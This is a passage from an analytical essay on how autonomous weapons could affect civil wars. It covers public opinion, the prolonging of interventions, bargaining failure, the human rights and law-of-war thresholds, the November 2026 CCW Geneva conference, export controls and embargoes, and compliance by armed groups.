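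Walsh and Schulzke expected the safety of autonomous weapons to add no more public support than drones already do, because a drone pilot is already far from the battlefield. Autonomy may even reduce support for a government somewhat. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention rated lowest in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89 out of 7. Respondents were judging the weapon rather than a decision to go to war, and many who dislike the weapon might support a war they consider necessary.

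Calling the enemy a terrorist group doesn't seem to win a government much more public support for using autonomous weapons. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed support for the weapons, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

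Some people's opposition to autonomous weapons may also be easier to overcome than others'. Horowitz and Maxey argue in *Morally opposed?* (2026) that the stability of these attitudes depends on moral conviction and on whether people care about the nature of the weapon or about its results. A government could win over people who care about results by telling them that its weapons rarely make mistakes. Voters would struggle to check this claim if the weapons were used in a remote province with no reporters.

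Leaders may also find war more attractive even if voters do not. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, found that robots had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention. Yet it concluded that autonomous weapons might make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost or increasing the political benefits of fighting. Its model, however, covered major powers confronting each other over a third country, not a government fighting rebels.

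### Longer campaigns

All these experiments concerned attacks that had not yet happened, but soldiers' deaths accumulate during a war. Fear of casualties did little to stop the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, though it made the long campaigns that followed harder to sustain. Autonomous weapons may therefore do more to prolong interventions than to encourage new ones.

Somalia offers a rough comparison between intervening with troops and with drones. The United States withdrew its troops within months of its losses in Mogadishu in 1993. It began drone strikes in Somalia in 2011 and was still bombing the country fifteen years later. Few American voters have had a personal reason to ask when that campaign will end. The drones cannot explain the whole difference, because the enemy and the aims had changed and Americans had become much more worried about terrorism.

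Low risk can also weaken a legislature's control over military action. In 2011 the United States joined an air campaign in Libya's civil war. American law generally requires the president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. President Barack Obama's administration argued that the law did not apply, partly because there were no American ground troops and little danger of American casualties. The campaign continued until October, and American drones carried out 145 strikes. Crewed aircraft flew many of the other missions, so a government can make this argument without using drones, but drones make it easier because they have no crew aboard.

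Drones can also shorten a war by helping one side to win. In 2020 Azerbaijan used them to destroy much of the Armenian side's armour in Nagorno-Karabakh, and the war ended after 44 days. But both armies fought with tanks along front lines, and only Azerbaijan had many drones. In Sudan, where both sides have drones, they have not brought the war closer to an end.

Foreign support of any kind seems to prolong civil wars. Patrick Regan's *Third-Party Interventions and the Duration of Intrastate Conflicts* (2002) examined 150 conflicts between 1945 and 1999 and found that outside intervention tended to make them longer, although this pattern may arise because outsiders join the wars that are hardest to end. Still, a supplier that sends drones instead of troops can keep a losing ally in the fight for years with little political risk.

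Uncrewed weapons may at least keep civil wars from spreading to the states that intervene in them. Bogosian notes that a state can accept compensation for a lost machine but not for a dead soldier. Turkey and the United Arab Emirates backed opposite sides in Libya with drones. Many of the drones were shot down, but the two countries did not go to war with each other, and this restraint made it easier for both to keep intervening.

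### Would a government still negotiate with rebels?

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because both sides lose lives and money by fighting, there is usually some deal that both should prefer to war. One reason they may fail to reach it is that each side is too optimistic about its chances of winning.

Suppose a government and rebels are fighting over a province worth 100 to each of them. The government thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, while the rebels think they have a 55 percent chance. If the war would cost the government 30, it expects to gain 80 − 30 = 50 by fighting, and will accept any deal worth at least that much. If the war would cost the rebels 20, they will accept 35. These demands add up to 85, which is less than the province is worth, so a deal is possible. If robots cut the government's cost to 10, it will demand 70. The demands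 then add up to 105, so no deal can satisfy both sides and the war goes on, even though neither side has raised its estimate of its chances.

If war took fewer lives and less money, fewer deals would be better for both sides than fighting, but some would remain as long as the two sides agreed about their odds of winning. New weapons make it harder to agree about the odds because neither side knows how well the weapons will work. A few months of fighting may show them, at least until one side gets a better drone or jammer.

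Mali fits this pattern fairly well. Its government signed a peace agreement with northern separatists in 2015. The army received Turkish TB2 drones in 2022, retook the separatist stronghold of Kidal with Russian help in November 2023, and abandoned the agreement two months later. The military rulers had never liked the agreement, and they had Russian fighters as well as drones, so they might have abandoned it even without the drones. Ethiopia's government, by contrast, signed a peace agreement in 2022 after drones had helped it stop a Tigrayan advance towards the capital. A government with an advantage may be willing to negotiate if the rebels will accept its terms.

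Autonomous weapons could also make compromise easier in one respect. A president who has lost 10,000 soldiers may reject a peace deal because it would seem to make their deaths pointless, but would not have that reason to reject it if the losses were drones.

It is harder to say whether more rebellions would begin. People may not dare to take up arms against a government with thousands of autonomous weapons. But a government that feels safe may refuse concessions that would have kept people from wanting to rebel, and rebels can buy cheap drones of their own.

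Autonomous weapons would probably make peace agreements harder to trust. Rebels who give up their weapons have to believe that the government will not attack them afterwards. A government could launch a warehouse full of autonomous drones overnight, whereas calling up conscripts it has sent home takes weeks or months, and the rebels may notice. Rebels who know this will want inspectors in the warehouse, or will keep some of their own weapons hidden.

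## Does the law restrain their use inside a country?

No treaty forbids a government from owning autonomous weapons, but the law limits how it may use them at home. Those limits depend on how violent the country is, because the rules on killing loosen once unrest becomes an armed conflict.

### From riot to civil war

During a riot or a police raid, human rights law applies to soldiers as well as police. The United Nations' Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990) allow officers to kill intentionally only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Officers must normally give a warning first, and arrest the person if they can. The principles are not a treaty, but courts use them to interpret the right to life, which most governments have accepted in treaties.

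An autonomous weapon could hardly meet this standard. A gun that returns fire might correctly detect that a man had shot at it, but it could not predict whether he would put down his pistol if somebody talked to him for ten minutes.

The law of war applies once there is an armed conflict. For civil conflicts the basic rule is Common Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949. It protects people who take no active part in the fighting, including fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to go on. The article does not define an armed conflict, so most lawyers use a test from the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal's Tadić decision of 1995, which requires protracted armed violence between a government and organised armed groups, or among such groups. The fighting can still be quite short. In 1997 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights decided that about thirty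 hours of fighting at an Argentine barracks had been enough.

Additional Protocol II of 1977 has more detailed rules but applies to fewer conflicts. It covers only those between a government and rebels who have a responsible command and hold enough territory to keep up military operations. Several states that have fought insurgents, including the United States, India and Myanmar, never ratified it. Many of its rules bind them anyway as customary law, which forms when states follow a practice because they consider it obligatory.

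| | Riot or crime | Common Article 3 | Additional Protocol II |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rules apply | At all times | Sustained fighting with an organised group | The group also holds territory and fights the government |
| Whom the state may kill | Someone about to take a life, as a last resort | Fighters, and civilians while they take part in the fighting | The same |
| What an autonomous weapon would have to do | Judge the threat, warn, and allow an arrest | Recognise surrender and serious wounds | Also spare civilians, and never serve to terrorise them or leave no survivors |

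Nobody has general authority to decide that a country has crossed a threshold. The test depends on facts, so a government cannot change which law applies by calling rebels criminals. In practice, though, the government acts on its own view first, and a court may review that view years later. Governments usually deny that they face a civil war, which should hold them to the stricter police rules, and occasionally a court enforces that. In *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia over the bombing of a Chechen village. It judged the bombing by human rights standards, partly because Russia had declared neither martial law nor a state of emergency there.

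A government that wants more freedom to kill may claim that it is in an armed conflict. In October 2025, after American forces had begun destroying boats that they said carried drugs, the Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Many lawyers rejected this claim. If they are right, the people on the boats were criminal suspects whom the navy could have arrested.

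The fighting in Haiti is near the legal threshold for armed conflict. If it meets that threshold, the law allows a drone attack on a sleeping gang member whose regular job is to fight. Otherwise the rules for policing apply, and the same attack is almost certainly unlawful.

### Why the Convention stops short of policing

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, originally covered wars between states and some wars of national liberation. In 2001 its parties extended it to the conflicts covered by Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, but the change applies only to states that accept it. They expressly excluded riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence".

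A rule on autonomous weapons under the Convention would therefore apply in a war like Sudan's but not to police clearing a square. Weapons law already makes this distinction for bullets that expand in the body. Armies may not use them, but many police forces prefer them because they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit someone else.

The 2001 amendment lets later protocols set their own scope, so the parties could give a new one a wider scope, but they have been narrowing the current draft. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Convention's expert group limited the draft to the law of war, where it had previously covered all international law, and that Russia and the United States insisted on weakening the text. The change removed human rights law, the part that matters most to protesters.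 The draft also covers only weapons that can kill, so an autonomous machine that fired tear gas might fall outside it even in a war.

Sudan signed the Convention without ratifying it, and Ethiopia, Myanmar and Haiti have not joined. A new protocol would not bind any of these four governments unless they chose to accept it.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly to urge the Convention's parties to move on to negotiations. Five voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea), and nine abstained, including China. The Assembly decides by majority but cannot compel states to act. The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

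Those parties met in Geneva from 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference and announced a deal at 4:30 a.m. on the 21st, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, sets out the adopted text. The text requires the expert group to produce an instrument that specifies how the law of war applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should carry it out. The group will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. The text does not use the word "negotiate" and leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. The experts are to recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol, but they too work by consensus, so a single state can block that recommendation.

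This is still slightly more than the previous mandate, from 2023, which was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward (release reproduced in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

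Most states wanted binding rules. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 in favour. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had asked for a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee on the subject, had proposed one by 2028, with fifteen days of talks a year (Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

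Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft text changed on the last night of the talks. Løvold supports a treaty, and part of the account is second-hand because the talks took place behind closed doors. On Friday the draft still provided for negotiating a protocol. By two in the morning it called only for negotiating an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and both had been removed by half past three. The head of the Russian delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

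Two European Union diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, as Russia and the United States did, Stanciuc reports. Turkey's position matters for civil wars because Turkish companies supply drones to several governments fighting rebels.

### The case that existing law is enough

In a paper before the conference, the United States said it preferred a non-binding text because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratifications. It argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed a first version by the end of 2029 and a report in 2031. Japan gave different reasons in a 2024 submission to the UN. It wanted effective rules that the countries with the most advanced technology would join, and thought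 that this required consensus.

The legal argument behind the American view, that the existing law of war is adequate, predates this conference. A minority of parties made it at talks in 2021, when most already wanted a new treaty, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). Attacking civilians is illegal whatever the weapon. A commander who sends an autonomous drone into a crowded market has broken the law just as if he had ordered a mortar crew to shell it, and he is still responsible for the attack. The September draft, which the conference endorsed, also states that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

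This argument is convincing about deliberate attacks, since a gap in the law isn't why the RSF bombs markets, but less so about mistakes. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that international criminal law generally requires intent, so a prosecutor would struggle to convict a commander whose drone caused deaths he had not foreseen, in a place where nobody was watching. The companies that wrote the software would face no liability under the September draft either. An army could obey every existing rule as it understood it and still kill many civilians through bad software, without anyone having committed a crime that a court could prove.

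A specific limit, such as a ban on autonomous weapons operating in towns, would be easier to judge because investigators would need to show only that one had been there, not what its owner was thinking. Even that could be hard to prove from wreckage.

### Which limits would matter most in a civil war

Under the September draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration and the area of an operation, and be able to switch the weapon off where feasible. A government could meet all these general limits and still send drones to hunt men with rifles in one valley for one night.

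The ICRC (2026) proposes two stricter rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and the second would limit all others to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, artillery and barracks. A pickup that carries ammunition is a military target only because of how someone is using it at the time, so the second rule would bar autonomous weapons from attacking it.

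Under these two rules, an army fighting another army would lose some uses of autonomous weapons but could still send autonomous drones after tanks, ships and radars. A government fighting insurgents would lose almost all uses, because its enemies are mostly people on foot, in houses and in ordinary vehicles. The rules would keep autonomous weapons away from the targets that software is least able to judge. Governments facing insurgencies will probably notice that the rules would also favour rebels, who could lawfully use the same weapons against the army's armoured vehicles.

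The ICRC also wants to ban weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. This matters everywhere, but it might do less to protect villagers, because a drone that attacks anyone carrying a long object at night behaves predictably.

None of these limits would cover remotely piloted drones or targeting software such as Lavender.

A treaty outside the Convention could go further. Human Rights Watch (2022) argued that the Convention's consensus rule made progress there unlikely and that states should negotiate elsewhere. Governments did this for landmines in 1997, and the resulting treaty bans their use "under any circumstances", which includes policing. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left because they want mines on their borders.

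### Export licences and embargoes

Most governments in civil wars import their drones, so the exporter can refuse the sale. Under the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, a party may not approve an export if it knows that the buyer will use the arms to attack civilians, and must refuse if there is an overriding risk of serious violations. The treaty has no special rule for autonomous weapons, but it already covers armed drones. Its export rules bind only countries that are parties to it. ACLED names five countries as suppliers of drones or drone technology in Sudan, and none is a party. Turkey and the United Arab Emirates have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Egypt, Russia and Iran have not signed.

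Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among 35 governments, members are supposed to refuse nearly all sales of drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The TB2 carries about 150 kilograms, and a quadcopter with targeting software carries far less, so this restriction does not cover most of the weapons that matter here.

Refusing to sell parts can work for a while. Canada suspended exports of a camera for the TB2 drone in 2020 and cancelled the licences in 2021, after finding that Turkey, contrary to its assurances, had let Azerbaijan use the cameras in Nagorno-Karabakh. The drone's maker switched to a Turkish camera. The small computers that run targeting software would be even harder to withhold. The Nvidia modules in the Molniya drones reached Russia despite American export restrictions.

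Arms embargoes imposed by the UN Security Council bind every state. The Kargu-2 reached Libya even though the country had been under one since 2011, and the UN panel that reported the drone called the embargo "totally ineffective". Countries on both sides of that war had broken it, and they or their allies had influence in the Council. The Council imposed an embargo in Sudan in 2004, but for more than two decades it covered only Darfur. Supplying drones to the RSF's base at Nyala, in Darfur, therefore breached the embargo, while supplying the army at Port Sudan did not.

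Embargoes still have some effect. They make suppliers hide their deliveries, which costs money and causes delays, and they give investigators a reason to examine wreckage. UN investigators were looking for weapons like the Kargu-2 in Libya only because of the embargo there.

### Do armed groups follow any of this?

Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions binds "each Party to the conflict", including rebels, although they never signed it. Rebels have less reason to obey it than soldiers in a war between states have to obey the laws of war, because a captured rebel can be tried for murder or treason even if he attacked only troops. Captured soldiers in a war between states are prisoners of war, and their captors may not punish them merely for fighting.

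In May 2023 Sudan's army and the RSF both signed a declaration in Jeddah promising to distinguish civilians from fighters, but they went on bombing civilians. Punishment is slow, if it comes at all. The International Criminal Court convicted a militia leader in 2025 for crimes committed in Darfur in 2003 and 2004.

Landmines are a more hopeful example. More than fifty armed groups have signed the Swiss organisation Geneva Call's pledge against anti-personnel mines, and some have destroyed their stocks. Many wanted recognition from abroad, and mines also maimed their own supporters. A similar pledge on autonomous weapons would be harder to check, because a group could hand over its drones for inspection and keep a copy of the software. Groups would also give up little by signing now, when few if any of them have such weapons.
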